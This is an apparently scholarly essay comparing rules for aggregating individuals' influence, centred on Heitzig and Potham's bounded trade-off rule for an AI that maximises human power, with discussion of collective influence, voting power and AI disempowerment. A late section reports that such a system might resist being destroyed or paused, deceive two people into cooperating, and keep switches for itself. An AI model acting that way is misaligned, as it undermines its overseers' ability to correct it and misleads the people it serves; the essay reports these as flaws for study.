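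A sum of *f*s keeps its order under every such shift only if *f*(*x* + δ) = *a f*(*x*) + *b*, where *a* and *b* depend on the shift δ but not on *x*. As *x* grows, *f*(*x*) and *f*(*x* + δ) both approach zero, so *b* must be zero. Each extra bit therefore multiplies *f* by the same factor, which is between 0 and 1 because *f* rises towards zero from below. Writing this factor as 2^(−ξ) gives *f*(*x*) = −α2^(−ξ*x*), where α is a positive constant. Composition additivity then requires *F* to turn products into sums, so *F* is a logarithm.

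Delay invariance alone allows three shapes: −2^(−ξ*x*), a straight line (the total rule), and 2^(ξ*x*), which favours inequality. Heitzig and Potham's proof uses either Pigou–Dalton or limited trade-off to exclude the last two, but this step is unnecessary because both grow without limit, so disempowerment focus already excludes them. Anyone who accepts the other axioms must therefore accept Pigou–Dalton and limited trade-off too, and a critic of the rule should concentrate on disempowerment focus and delay invariance.

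The 2025 paper gives a good reason for delay invariance. If the AI system learns of a possible disaster that would reduce everyone's chance of attaining every goal by the same factor, Heitzig and Potham think this shouldn't change what the system does. But if all chances of success are halved, everyone loses 2 bits under ζ = 2, the exponent they favour for measuring individual influence. Someone with 10 bits still has 8, while someone with 2 bits has none. It seems reasonable to think that helping the second person has become more urgent compared with helping the first, but delay invariance doesn't allow this. At ξ = 1, a small gain to the second person counts 256 times as much as the same gain to the first, both before and after the halving.

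### How much one person can lose

The 2025 paper set ξ to 1 so that an AI system would not take away one person's last yes-or-no choice to benefit another person. The later paper generalises this to *k* beneficiaries. If *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gains to *k* others who start with 1 bit each can make up for taking one person from 1 bit to zero.

Before the change, the *k* + 1 people contribute (*k* + 1) × 2^(−ξ) to the sum, which is at most 1 because *k* + 1 is at most 2^ξ. Afterwards, the person with zero bits contributes 2^0 = 1, and each of the others still contributes more than zero, however much they gain. The sum has therefore risen, so the score has fallen.

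At ξ = 1, this protects people against one beneficiary but not against two. Three people with 1 bit each together contribute 1.5. If one falls to zero and the others rise above 2 bits, the sum falls below 1.5, which counts as an improvement under the rule. One person has lost their only choice so that two others can have slightly more than four options instead of two. Protecting someone's last bit against *k* beneficiaries requires ξ to be at least log₂(*k* + 1). The minimum is about 3.3 for the other nine people in a society of ten, and about 33 for everyone else on Earth.

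In a large population, each beneficiary needs to gain almost nothing to make up for one person's loss. Suppose eight billion others have 1 bit each and ξ = 1. A total gain of 1.44 bits, spread evenly among them, makes up for one person losing their last bit. The total rule would require a gain of 1 bit, so the two rules are almost equally permissive here.

The rule is much stricter when many people lose and one gains. If 14 people each lose a tenth of a bit, no gain to a fifteenth person who started with the same influence can make up for their losses. This protection is desirable against a ruler like the one in B, and it gets stronger as the number of losers grows.

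Economists had already studied functions of this shape, called Kolm–Pollak functions. In *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2024) ask how much one of two people with equal incomes may have to give up if the other could become infinitely rich. Translated into bits, the answer for this rule is 1/ξ, whatever level the two start from. With *k* beneficiaries instead of one, it is log₂(*k* + 1)/ξ.

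The rule therefore protects a person's last bit no more than any other. At ξ = 1, gains to someone who started with the same number of bits can never justify the loss of a whole bit, which is half of a person's options, whether that person has 10 bits or only one. Fleurbaey and Zambrano see a serious disadvantage in this kind of function, because it guarantees nothing to people who start with less than the fixed amount. At ξ = 1, someone with 0.9 bits can lose all of them if another person with 0.9 bits rises above 3.8. In trade-offs between two people who start equal, Atkinson's rule for bits with ε = 2 would let a person with 10 bits lose up to 5, but someone with 0.9 bits would always keep at least 0.45.

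Fleurbaey and Zambrano propose functions that protect a larger fraction of a person's income the poorer they are. This pattern also seems better for influence if people's first few choices matter most, but adopting it would mean giving up delay invariance.

Heitzig and Potham accept that such strong aversion to inequality may look extreme, and defend it with the idea of minimal individual rights. They cite Pattanaik and Suzumura's *Individual Rights and Social Evaluation* (1996), which describes rights as game forms. A game form specifies what each person may do and the outcome of each combination of actions, without specifying what anyone wants. In this framework, people can have preferences about how a decision is made as well as about its outcome.

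The comparison with rights is only partly convincing. We usually expect a right to hold even if two people would benefit from violating it, but at ξ = 1 the protection can fail when two people would benefit. Rights also concern particular matters, such as whom to marry, while the rule protects only an amount of influence. Individualism makes the score depend only on the list of influences, so the score leaves out the preferences about decision procedures that Pattanaik and Suzumura wanted to include.

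### Choosing ξ

The axioms require ξ to be positive but don't say how large it should be. The ranking of the five futures depends on it:

| ξ | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | E, B, A, C, D |
| 1 | E, C, A, D, B |
| 1.2 | C, E, A, D, B |
| 2 | C, A, E, D, B |
| 7 | C, A, D, E, B |

The first row matches the ranking by total influence, and the last matches the maximin ranking. A moves ahead of B at about 0.007, so almost any aversion to inequality is enough to reject the ruler. C overtakes E at about 1.07, just above the value that Heitzig and Potham chose in 2025. D overtakes E at about 6.6.

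Going from C to E takes 3 bits from the tenth person and gives the other nine 3.5 bits each. When ten people start equal, gains to nine of them can justify a loss to the tenth only if that loss is less than log₂(10)/ξ bits. At ξ = 1 the limit is about 3.3 bits, and gains of 3.5 bits each are large enough to justify the 3-bit loss. Once ξ exceeds about 1.11, the limit falls below 3 bits, and no gain to the nine could justify the loss. Whether E or C is the best future therefore depends on a difference in ξ that nobody could defend on principle.

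One could try to estimate ξ by surveying people. Applied to options instead of bits, this rule is Atkinson's rule with ε = 1 + ξ, so ξ = 1 corresponds to ε = 2. Fleurbaey and Zambrano cite two surveys about income, which found an average ε of 2.9 among students and 3.27 in a representative sample from Ontario. If people were as averse to inequality in options as to inequality in income, ξ would be roughly 2, and C and A would both rank above E.

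That condition is doubtful, and people's answers also depend on how the question is phrased. An ε of 2 means that it is worth giving someone a dollar even if this costs a person twice as rich 4 dollars, which sounds wasteful. It also means that no gain to one person, however large, can justify taking more than half the income of someone who started out equally rich, which sounds generous to the person who gains. Fleurbaey and Zambrano expect the second phrasing to push people towards higher values. The 2025 paper describes ξ = 1 differently: taking one option from someone with 100 requires giving at least two more to another person with 100, or at least five more to a person with 200.

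### Adding people lowers the score

If *n* people have *I* bits each, the sum is *n* × 2^(−ξ*I*), so

*P* = ξ*I* − log₂ *n*

Doubling the population lowers the score by 1, unless everyone also gains 1/ξ bits. Adding people also lowers the score when people have unequal influence, because any newcomer with finite influence adds a positive amount to the sum. The score falls even if nobody else loses influence and the newcomer has more than anyone else.

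At ξ = 1, a world of eight billion people with 32 bits of influence each (over four billion options per person) scores −0.9, while a world of one person with no influence scores zero. The rule avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but only by ranking the world with one powerless person above the world with eight billion very powerful people.

The problem doesn't arise in Heitzig and Potham's model because its list of people is fixed. It would arise for an AI system whose actions affected how many children people have, since each birth would count against an action. As under the average rule, the dead would have to stay on the list with zero bits. Otherwise, the score would rise from 1.36 to 4.83 if the person left out in E died.

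One fix is to average the contributions instead of adding them, which raises every score by log₂ *n*. A society in which everyone has the same *I* then scores ξ*I*, whatever its size. At ξ = 1, E scores 4.69, C 4.5, A 4.15, D 2 and B 1.15. These figures are easier to interpret because, like Atkinson's, they are equally distributed equivalents.

The per-person version does not satisfy the disempowerment focus axiom. If 70 people with unlimited influence joined D without affecting the ten who live there, its score would rise from 2 to 5, the same as if all 80 people had 5 bits each. The axiom was meant to prevent such a rise, since the ten would still have only four options each. Without the axiom, either Pigou–Dalton or limited trade-off, which were redundant before, is needed to rule out the total rule.

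The two versions give the same ranking for decisions that leave the population unchanged. The per-person version seems better for comparing societies of different sizes, because a few extremely powerful newcomers are a less common problem than ordinary population growth.

### Time, risk and soft maximisation

*P* describes a single moment. To judge a whole future, Heitzig and Potham apply similar calculations to time and to uncertainty:

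*L* = −log₂ E[(2^(−η*P*₀) + γ2^(−η*P*₁) + γ²2^(−η*P*₂) + …)^ρ]

Here *P*₀, *P*₁ and so on are the scores at successive moments, and E is the average over possible futures. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later moments count for less. Larger values of η (eta) favour steady scores over time, and larger values of ρ (rho) favour safe futures over risky ones.

Suppose we ignore discounting and set η and ρ to 1. Two moments with a score of 2 are better than one with 0 and one with 4, because ¼ + ¼ is less than 1 + 1/16. The rule also penalises risk, so for a single moment, a coin toss between 0 and 4 is only as good as a guaranteed score of 0.91. The axioms for time and risk would allow rules that are neutral about unevenness or favour it. Heitzig and Potham choose rules that penalise it because they want the AI system to reduce uncertainty and avoid large swings in people's power.

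Because the rule combines people first and moments second, it gives rotation in office the same score as permanent rule. Suppose Ana and Ben take turns in an office that gives its holder 5 bits and leaves the other person with 1. The score at each moment is the same as if Ben held the office permanently. Heitzig and Potham also describe the opposite order, which scores each person's whole life and then combines the lives. With ρ = 1, this version scores rotation higher if ξ is above 1, so it looks more attractive to anyone worried about entrenched power. They chose to combine people first mainly for practical reasons, including that it gives a measure of humanity's power at the present moment.

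The AI system would maximise *L* only softly, meaning it would usually but not always pick the best action. A number β sets how strongly it favours better actions. With β = 5, it is 32 times as likely to choose an action that scores one bit higher than another. Heitzig and Potham chose this approach because they think any measure of power will miss something important, and a system that fully maximised the measure might sacrifice whatever it missed. However, the system could still take very bad actions. With β = 1 and two available actions, one 10 bits worse than the other, it would choose the worse one about once in a thousand times.

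### Splitting resources between two people

Heitzig and Potham show that an AI system dividing a stock of resources between two people will prefer an equal split if influence grows in proportion to resources or with diminishing returns. In the 2025 paper, they also found an equal split best in a more detailed model, where money buys control over yes-or-no features of the world that would otherwise depend on coin tosses.

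With increasing returns, the result depends on how much there is to divide. Suppose *m* units of money bring *m*²/12 bits, as in the earlier example where the total rule gave all 12 units to one person. At ξ = 1, this rule splits the 12 units equally. Each person then has 3 bits, for a score of 2, while giving everything to one of them would score very close to zero.

But with only 6 units, an equal split gives each person 0.75 bits and scores −0.25. Giving everything to one person gives them 3 bits and the other zero, and scores higher, at −0.17, so the rule leaves the other person with nothing. Heitzig and Potham report a similar case where one person gets everything, and another where one gets about 14% and the other gets the rest. The rule therefore protects the weak least reliably when resources are scarce and an equal split would give each person less than one bit.

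### One simulated human

The 2025 paper includes a small test in a simulated grid of squares. A locked door separated a simulated human from the square they wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which square that was, and treated every open square as a possible goal. It learned by trial and error, with ξ = 1, to maximise the human's long-term power. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and then moved out of the way.

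This shows that the goal can produce helpful behaviour without any information about what the person wants. It doesn't test how the rule combines different people's influence, because there was only one human. With a single person, *P* is ξ*I*, and nobody else's influence can be traded against theirs.

Disempower-Grid, the test suite with a user and a bystander, would be a natural place to try the rule. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, a revised version of that research, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) prove that an assistant will disempower the bystander if it helps the user at the bystander's expense often enough and its other actions don't benefit the bystander enough to compensate. In their experiments, how often the bystander was disempowered depended greatly on the assistant's objective, even on the same layouts, so a different aggregation rule might well change the results.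 But they set aside objectives that combine the two people's empowerment, so their main experiments don't test one.

Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find flaws in the whole approach, and for tests in large environments with real people. They worry that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model of the world, so that the AI system calculates that it has empowered people when it hasn't. They also expect some behaviour that many people would object to. The system would usually prevent people from destroying it, because people would then permanently lose its help, and it might sometimes refuse to be paused.

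The AI system might also deceive people. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, two people can each cooperate or defect, and each has a single goal. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector is certain to succeed and the cooperator has a one-in-three chance. If both cooperate, each has a three-in-four chance. Each person does best by doing the opposite of what they expect from the other, so the AI system can make both cooperate by convincing each that the other will defect. At ξ = 1 and ζ = 2, this raises *P* from −3.32 to −1.83. The total rule would favour the same deception, so the fault isn't specific to this aggregation rule. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for false beliefs about other people's behaviour.

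In another of their examples, the AI system opens a series of boxes of switches, and each switch controls some feature of the world. Fewer than half of the switches in each box have labels that a human can read. The system hands those over and keeps the rest, because they are useless to the human and handing them over would take time. Human influence and *P* rise with every box, but the system gains more switches than the human does. *P* does not reflect the system's gain, because it measures only human influence. It also measures only what people can do as individuals, although Heitzig and Potham suggest that one could measure the power of groups as well.

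## Why individual influence may not add up to collective influence

In 1983, the philosopher G. A. Cohen described ten people in a locked room. Any of them can unlock the door with a key, but it opens only once and lets only one person out. In a second room, the door keeps opening and all ten could leave in turn. In either room, each person can leave or stay while the others stay put, so each has one yes-or-no choice, or 1 bit of influence. A rule that uses only these individual amounts must give both rooms the same score, even though more people can leave the second.

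The rooms differ in the group's collective influence, meaning what its members can bring about by acting together. In the first room they can bring about 11 outcomes (everyone stays, or one of the ten leaves), which is about 3.5 bits. In the second, any combination of people can leave, so there are 1,024 outcomes, or 10 bits. Cohen thought workers under capitalism were like the people in the first room. Even if any one of them could leave the working class, they could not all leave together, so he called the class collectively unfree.

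### Repairing the list

In *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, Schmidt still defends adding up individual freedom. Freedom is valuable mainly because of what it does for individual people, and Isaiah Berlin warned that talk of a community's freedom can become an excuse for restricting its members. Counting collective freedom also requires deciding which groups matter, since one person may belong to a social class, a congregation and the set of people who share her surname. Schmidt calls this the Selection Problem and doubts that anyone has a principled answer.

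On this view, the individual entries for the locked room are wrong. Each prisoner could trap the other nine at any moment, and under Philip Pettit's account of domination this makes all ten less free, even if nobody ever uses the key. To escape this threat by leaving first, a prisoner must trap everyone else.

A simpler fix would be to count only the freedoms that everyone could use at once. John Gray objected that a telephone network can't carry every subscriber's call at the same time, yet nobody thinks this makes subscribers unfree. Schmidt's account fits this case better, because other subscribers could block a call only by acting together, which they rarely do, whereas a single prisoner can trap nine others.

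Heitzig and Potham's measure gives a similar result by averaging over everything other people might want. Suppose each of the other nine is as likely to want to leave as to stay, and everyone who wants to leave has an equal chance of getting the key. Ana then gets out only one time in five when she tries. With ζ = 2, she has about 0.06 bits in the first room, compared with 1 bit in the second. Telephone subscribers lose almost nothing on this measure, since they rarely all want to call at once.

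The locked room shows that each entry in the list has to reflect what other people might do, but it is not a decisive objection to list-based rules. Voting is a harder case, because entries that reflect this can still leave out most of what a group can achieve.

### Voting power

A person's voting power is the chance that their vote decides the result when everyone else votes at random. Lionel Penrose proposed this measure in 1946, and John Banzhaf arrived at it independently in 1965. Consider 101 people who must choose between yes and no:

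- In a dictatorship, one person's vote always decides. That person has a voting power of 1 and everyone else has zero, so the total is 1.
- Under majority rule, a vote decides the result only if the other 100 people split evenly. This happens about 8% of the time, so the total is about 8.
- Under an odd-number rule, the result is yes if the number of yes votes is odd. Anyone who switches their vote switches the result, so everyone has a voting power of 1 and the total is 101.

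The odd-number rule has by far the highest total, but at most one of the 101 voters can use their vote to choose the result. To tell which vote will produce the result they want, a voter has to know how the other 100 people voted, so they have to vote last.

Both measures of individual influence detect the problem with the odd-number rule if voters don't know how the others voted. But they disagree about the other two rules:

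| Voting rule | Total voting power | Total channel capacity (bits) | Total individual power, ζ = 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship | 1 | 1 | −99 |
| Majority | 8.0 | 0.46 | −79 |
| Odd number of yes votes | 101 | 0 | −101 |

The last column is negative because Heitzig and Potham's measure gives −1 bit to anyone for whom the result is a coin toss. The three rules rank in a different order in each column. Yet if all 101 people agreed on what they wanted, they could get it under any of the rules, so their collective influence is always 1 bit.

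Total voting power is useful for ordinary voting rules, where an extra yes vote can never turn a yes outcome into a no. For these rules, it equals the average number of voters who get their way minus the average number who don't. No rule of this kind has a higher total than majority rule, where winners outnumber losers by about eight on average. Under the odd-number rule, an extra yes vote can turn a yes outcome into a no, so its total of 101 doesn't measure this difference.

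Adding up individual figures also leaves out the influence people gain by acting together. Under majority rule, one voter gets the result they want about 54% of the time. Ten people who always vote the same way get it about 85% of the time, and twenty get it about 99% of the time. Measured separately, the ten people's channel capacities add up to less than 0.05 bits, but as a bloc they have about 0.40 bits, nearly nine times as much.

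Gelman's *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* shows that voters who form a coalition can raise their own voting power but reduce other people's by enough to lower the electorate's average. Suppose three of nine voters agree to settle each question among themselves by majority and then cast all three votes together. Their voting power rises from 0.27 to 0.39, but everyone else's falls from 0.27 to 0.16, and the average falls to 0.23. If the other six voters respond by forming two blocs of three, everyone ends up with 0.25, less than at the start.

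All these figures assume that other people vote at random, so they describe the voting rule and not the society that uses it. By these measures, a member of a minority that loses every vote has the same voting power as anyone else.

### The power of a group to act

The sociologist James Coleman thought that measures of members' power left out something about the group. *The use of Coleman's power indices* (Leech, 2002) lists the three measures he proposed in 1971. The power of a collectivity to act is the share of all possible combinations of votes that would pass a proposal. The other two measures describe individual members. The power to prevent action is a member's chance of being able to block a proposal that would otherwise pass, and the power to initiate action is a member's chance of being able to pass one that would otherwise fail.

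With 101 voters, half of all possible combinations of yes and no votes pass a proposal under majority rule. Under unanimity only one combination does, so the group's power to act, measured as the share of combinations that pass, is less than one in a million trillion trillion. Each member can block any proposal but has hardly any power to initiate action. If the list of individual influences recorded only the power to veto, unanimity would look like the most empowering rule possible.

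Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, an earlier version of the work, found that the United Nations Security Council's voting rules left it almost unable to act from the start, and that enlarging it made this worse. The council originally had eleven members, and a proposal needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members. If we ignore abstentions, 57 of the 2,048 possible combinations of votes pass a proposal, or 2.8%. With fifteen members and nine votes required, the share falls to 2.6%.

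A low power to act protects people from one another, and a constitution may deliberately make some changes difficult. But a low power to act also favours whatever happens when people don't agree. In future D, requiring everyone to agree before changing course would give each person a veto and leave the machines' arrangements in place.

### Whether the amount of power is fixed

These examples assume that a society's total influence can rise or fall. Many people have thought of power as a fixed quantity, so that one person can gain it only if someone else loses it. *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?* (Read, 2011) traces this view from ancient Chinese and Javanese thought to present-day theorists of international relations such as Robert Gilpin, who holds that one state's gain in power is necessarily another's loss. Read also points out that Thomas Hobbes, who saw power struggles everywhere,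 defined power as a person's present means to obtain some future good. Under this definition, one person can gain power without anyone else losing it.

C. Wright Mills argued in *The Power Elite* (1956) that a small group dominated the mass of Americans. According to Who Rules America's *power structure research*, the group consisted of the corporate rich, political insiders and military leaders. The sociologist Talcott Parsons objected that Mills considered only how people divide power, and not how a society produces it. The encyclopedia entry *collective and distributive power* explains that Parsons distinguished distributive power, the power of A over B, which one can gain only at the other's expense, from collective power, which A and B have together and can increase by cooperating.

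Parsons was right that cooperation can create power, but this doesn't show that Mills was wrong about who held it. *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons* (*Sociology*, 1968) argued that Parsons's account was at least as partisan as the view it was meant to replace, because it set aside most of the main points in dispute. Read considers Parsons's theory and Hannah Arendt's the two most developed alternatives to the fixed-sum view, and finds both insightful but flawed.

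Distinguishing power over people from the power to do things resolves much of the disagreement. Bales argues that domination always has a loser, because it requires someone to dominate. But several people can gain the power to do things at once. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich, and the patients who recover can also do more than before. Individual influence is a power to do things, so there is no general reason for the total to stay the same.

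The philosopher Hillel Steiner argued that even freedom of this kind has a fixed total. As *Escape from Leviathan and the Nature of Liberty* (2006) explains, Steiner holds that Ana is free to do something only if she possesses, or would possess, the physical things the action requires. If she possesses them, Ben doesn't, so her freedom implies his unfreedom. Transferring things between people therefore changes who is free but not the total amount of freedom.

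A reply in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory* argues that two people can both be free to take the same seat on the same bus, if neither would find the other sitting in it. Steiner's definition excludes this because it requires that everyone be able to use all their freedoms together, the same condition that caused trouble with the telephone. Ian Carter, who agrees with Steiner that freedom is a matter of quantity, also rejects a fixed total. An arsonist who burns down a library takes options away from thousands of people and gains hardly any. The number of things people could do with physical objects could change even if the number of objects were fixed.

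If Steiner's claim held for influence, the total rule would be useless for comparing human societies of the same size, except to show how much influence had passed to machines in each.

### Groups as agents

A group can't use its collective influence unless it can decide what to do. Christian List and Philip Pettit examined this problem in *Group Agency* (2011). Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara agree that a dam should be built only if it is both safe and affordable. Ana thinks it is both. Ben thinks it is safe but too expensive, and Cara thinks it is affordable but unsafe. Separate majorities believe that the dam is safe and that it is affordable, but a majority opposes building it.

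If the three vote on every question, the group's views contradict one another. List and Pettit conclude that, to keep its views consistent, a group must sometimes go against the majority of its members on a particular question. If the three voted only on safety and cost and accepted whatever follows, they would build the dam, although only Ana favours it. If they voted only on whether to build, they would not build it. Each person has one vote under either procedure, but the outcome depends on which one they use, so whoever chooses the procedure may have more influence than any voter.

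This suggests that one answer to the Selection Problem is to count only groups that can make decisions. Frank Hindriks argues that only such groups can be free or unfree, which would exclude ten strangers in a locked room. But a group's influence may do little for its members. An army of conscripts can decide and act very effectively, even though most of its soldiers have less influence than they had at home.

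Another answer, which Heitzig and Potham suggest in a footnote, is to measure how well every possible subgroup can attain collective goals and base the overall score on all of those figures instead of only on individuals'. They don't develop the idea, but it does distinguish Cohen's two rooms. If everyone outside it stays put, a subgroup of *k* people can bring about *k* + 1 outcomes in the first room and 2 to the power *k* in the second. Applied to all 1,023 subgroups, their bounded trade-off rule with ξ = 1 gives the first room −7.5 and the second −5.8. Applied to individuals, it gives both rooms −2.3.

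Scoring every subgroup avoids having to choose between them, but it treats a random set of strangers the same way as a trade union. Unless the measure accounts for how hard it is for strangers to coordinate, it will count influence that they could never use. The number of subgroups is also a practical obstacle, since for eight billion people it has about 2.4 billion digits.

A score that counted only the subgroups able to guarantee the result they want would rate majority rule and dictatorship equally. With 101 voters, exactly half of all subgroups are large enough to do this under majority rule, and under a dictatorship exactly half include the dictator. Majority rule scores higher if partial influence also counts. A bloc of twenty that wins 99% of the time then counts for nearly as much as one that always wins, while a subgroup without the dictator still gets the result it wants only half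 the time.

### Control at the scale of humanity

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, begin with what a person or group can achieve, and define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably reach them. This requires four things:

- The ability to set goals, and to change them later.
- A working "control loop", which senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes.
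- Enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- Parts whose own goals don't conflict too much with those of the whole.

Humanity meets these conditions in an unusual way. Chin and colleagues describe it as having no defined locus of authority, no explicit objectives and no designed control loop. Its goals emerge from the interaction of billions of people and countless institutions. It can still act, as it did when scientists found that chemicals called CFCs were thinning the ozone layer and governments agreed to ban them. The bans worked well enough for the layer to begin recovering. No individual could have done this, so most of the influence people used was collective.

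An account of this kind can include losses that a list of individual influences leaves out. Chin and colleagues worry that people and institutions will rely on a few similar AI systems, and so share one mistake instead of making many unrelated ones. They cite an estimate that, by late 2025, three companies held 88% of the market for providing businesses with access to language models.

Suppose 101 people vote on a question that has a right answer, and each of them independently gets it right 60% of the time. The majority is then right about 98% of the time. If they all start to follow the same AI adviser, which is right 80% of the time, each person's judgment improves, but the majority is now right only 80% of the time because everyone makes the same mistakes. If they also use the adviser for private yes-or-no choices, and their accuracy there also rises from 60% to 80%, each person's influence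 over such a choice rises by about 0.8 bits on Heitzig and Potham's measure. A list that covered only private choices would therefore show a gain for all 101 people, even though the group had become much worse at getting what it wanted.

Chin and colleagues do not combine their four conditions into a single score, so their account can't rank one society above another when each does better on a different condition. They also stress that control is relative to who has it and at what level. A government can gain control while its citizens lose it, so someone still has to decide whose control matters most.

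### Disenfranchisement and the single dictator

Bales distinguishes three ways in which AI might disempower people:

- *Domination* means that AI systems have illegitimate power over humans. Power over someone isn't always illegitimate: a basketball coach may direct a team with its consent and for its benefit.
- *Incapacitation* means that people lose the ability to build good lives, for example by finding food and shelter or forming relationships.
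- *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

The first two can happen to one person at a time, but disenfranchisement concerns the species and could happen even if everyone had plenty of individual influence. For example, each person might choose freely among thousands of careers, homes and hobbies while machines made every decision about law, war and the use of resources. A measure based on people's private choices would then be very high under any aggregation rule, even though humanity would be completely disenfranchised.

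Bales treats disenfranchisement as a matter of degree, but he counts a dictator's influence as human influence. As an aggregation rule, avoiding disenfranchisement therefore resembles the opposite of maximin. A society satisfies the rule if its most influential person has enough influence over civilisation, however little everyone else has. Moving influence from the weakest people to the strongest can never make a society worse by this standard.

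The standard still matters for a serious reason. Bales observes that people who want humanity to survive currently make many of the decisions that affect its survival. This protects against extinction, and AI systems that didn't care about human flourishing would remove that protection. Even a selfish dictator would normally want some humans to survive. The standard also fits Bales's question of what would follow if AI systems seized power. He recognises that a group of people could use AI to disempower everyone else, but sets that possibility aside.

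The objection is that one person's influence is not humanity's influence in any sense most people would care about. Bales himself relates disenfranchisement to a loss of "power-with", the ability to act with others towards shared ends. Under a dictator, almost everyone loses that ability for the decisions that matter most, but humanity doesn't count as disenfranchised. It would be odd to tell the dictator's subjects that they still shared in shaping civilisation because a human was in charge.

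A single decision maker also provides much weaker protection against extinction. Suppose anyone in power has a 1% chance of being willing to gamble with humanity's survival. A dictator would take the gamble one time in 100, while three people who judged independently and decided by majority would take it about one time in 3,400.

A dictator would also be an easy target for manipulation, because AI systems would need to influence only one person rather than the millions they would have to influence in a democracy. Bales notes that AI systems might shape civilisation indirectly by influencing what people want and believe. He doesn't classify this as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues.

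## How the choice of rule changes the judgment of AI futures

Future B, in which one person rules, is the best of the five futures under one aggregation rule and the worst under several others. The table compares the main rules. Future A is roughly the present, everyone in C has the same influence, machines run most things in D, and in E, AI empowers everyone except one person.

| Rule | Ranking, best first |
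|---|---|
| Most influential person | B, A, E, C, D |
| Total or average (bits) | E, B, A, C, D |
| Atkinson, ε = ½ | E, C, A, B, D |
| Atkinson, ε = 1 | E, C, A, D, B |
| Bounded trade-off, ξ = 1 | E, C, A, D, B |
| Median person | E, C, A, D, B |
| Maximin | C, A, D, E, B |

Scoring a society by its most influential person resembles Bales's definition of disenfranchisement, which counts a dictator's influence as humanity's. The median rule ranks people by influence and uses the middle person's score, or the average of the fifth and sixth scores if there are ten people. It is useful for judging how a change would affect ordinary people.

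The median rule gives the same ranking as the bounded trade-off rule at ξ = 1, but this is a coincidence. The median rule puts E first because the tenth person's 1.5 bits don't affect the median. The bounded rule counts those 1.5 bits heavily, so E only narrowly comes first. If that person lost all their influence, E would fall to third place under the bounded rule but stay first under the median rule. Four of the ten people in C could lose all their influence without changing the median.

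### How much gain makes up for a loss

A rule's exchange rate shows more directly than a ranking whether gains for a few can offset losses for many. Suppose one of the nine ordinary people in A falls from 4 bits to 3. The middle column shows how many bits the tenth person, who starts with 10, would have to gain to offset that loss. The last column shows the gain required if all nine lose one bit each.

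| Rule | One person loses a bit | All nine lose a bit |
|---|---|---|
| Most influential person | 0 | 0 |
| Total or average | 1 | 9 |
| Atkinson, ε = ½ | 1.8 | 21 |
| Atkinson, ε = 1 | 3.3 | 123 |
| Atkinson, ε = 2 | 50 | No gain is enough |
| Bounded trade-off, ξ = 1 | No gain is enough | No gain is enough |
| Maximin | No gain is enough | No gain is enough |
| Median person | 0 | No gain is enough |

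With ε = 1, the gain the tenth person needs to offset the others' losses rises much faster than the number of people who lose, because each further bit for the tenth person counts for less than the one before. With ε = 2, offsetting a single lost bit would require multiplying the tenth person's options by about a quadrillion.

Under the bounded rule, further gains for the tenth person count for almost nothing. Heitzig and Potham intended this, because they wanted the weight of the most powerful people to approach zero as their power grows without limit.

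The median rule has the strangest exchange rates, because it protects people who lose influence only if there are enough of them. If four of the nine lost all their influence and the tenth person gained nothing, the median would stay at 4 bits. If a fifth also lost even one bit, the median would fall, and no gain for the tenth person could restore it.

### Comparisons that don't depend on the degree of inequality aversion

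Some comparisons come out the same under every rule that is increasing and averse to inequality, so we can make them without choosing a value of ε or ξ. Economists identify these comparisons using generalised Lorenz dominance. The original Lorenz curve shows what share of all income the poorest tenth, fifth and so on receive. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) explain that people saw the curve mainly as a description of inequality until economists proved that it also shows where a whole class of welfare functions agree. Shorrocks (1983) extended the comparison to societies with different total incomes.

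The test ranks people from least to most influential and keeps a running total of their influence. One society dominates another if its running total is never lower and is higher at some point.

| Future | Lowest 1 | Lowest 2 | Lowest 5 | Lowest 9 | All 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 | 20 | 36 | 46 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 49 |
| C | 4.5 | 9 | 22.5 | 40.5 | 45 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 10 | 18 | 20 |
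| E | 1.5 | 9.5 | 33.5 | 65.5 | 73.5 |

The column for the lowest person gives the maximin ranking, and the column for all ten gives the ranking by total. A society dominates another only if it does at least as well in both columns and everywhere in between.

In *Dominance Criteria for Critical-Level Generalized Utilitarianism*, Trannoy and Weymark (2007) set out the theorem behind the test. One list dominates another exactly when its average score is at least as high for every increasing, concave scoring function. That covers the total rule, every rule in Atkinson's family and the bounded trade-off rule at any ξ. They trace the result for populations of equal size to a 1949 proof by Tomić, and add that it also holds for rules that don't add up scores, provided they satisfy similar general conditions.

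When influence is measured in bits, the test settles three of the ten pairs: A is better than D, C is better than D, and E is better than B. Monotonicity had already settled the two involving D, so only the judgment that E is better than B depends on the theorem.

That judgment follows in two steps. First, the ruler in B gives half a bit to one person and about 4.3 bits to each of the other eight, which leaves the ruler and those eight with about 5.3 bits each. This is an improvement by the Pigou–Dalton principle. Then the same nine people each gain another 2.7 bits, which produces E and is an improvement by monotonicity. Whenever one list dominates another, a similar series of transfers and gains leads from the worse list to the better one.

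So anyone with any aversion to inequality should rank a society with one ruler (B) below one where AI greatly empowers nine people but not the tenth. The total rule gives the same ranking, although it includes no aversion to inequality. The ranking reverses if we judge a society by its most influential person, or if we count options instead of bits, since B has by far the most options.

The test settled only three of the ten pairs, but these futures were invented to make the rules disagree. In international comparisons of income, it has settled more than 80% of pairs. Beach and Davidson (2025) provide statistical procedures for applying the test to samples, which they illustrate with Canadian census data. If researchers ever measure influence in large surveys, they could use the same methods to check whether a change was an improvement before debating the value of ε.

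### Where the degree of aversion matters

For the other seven pairs, the judgment depends on how averse to inequality one is. The table shows the value of ξ at which the judgment of each pair changes under the bounded trade-off rule.

| Pair | Better at low ξ | Better at high ξ | Verdict changes at |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | A | 0.007 |
| B and C | B | C | 0.009 |
| A and C | A | C | 0.10 |
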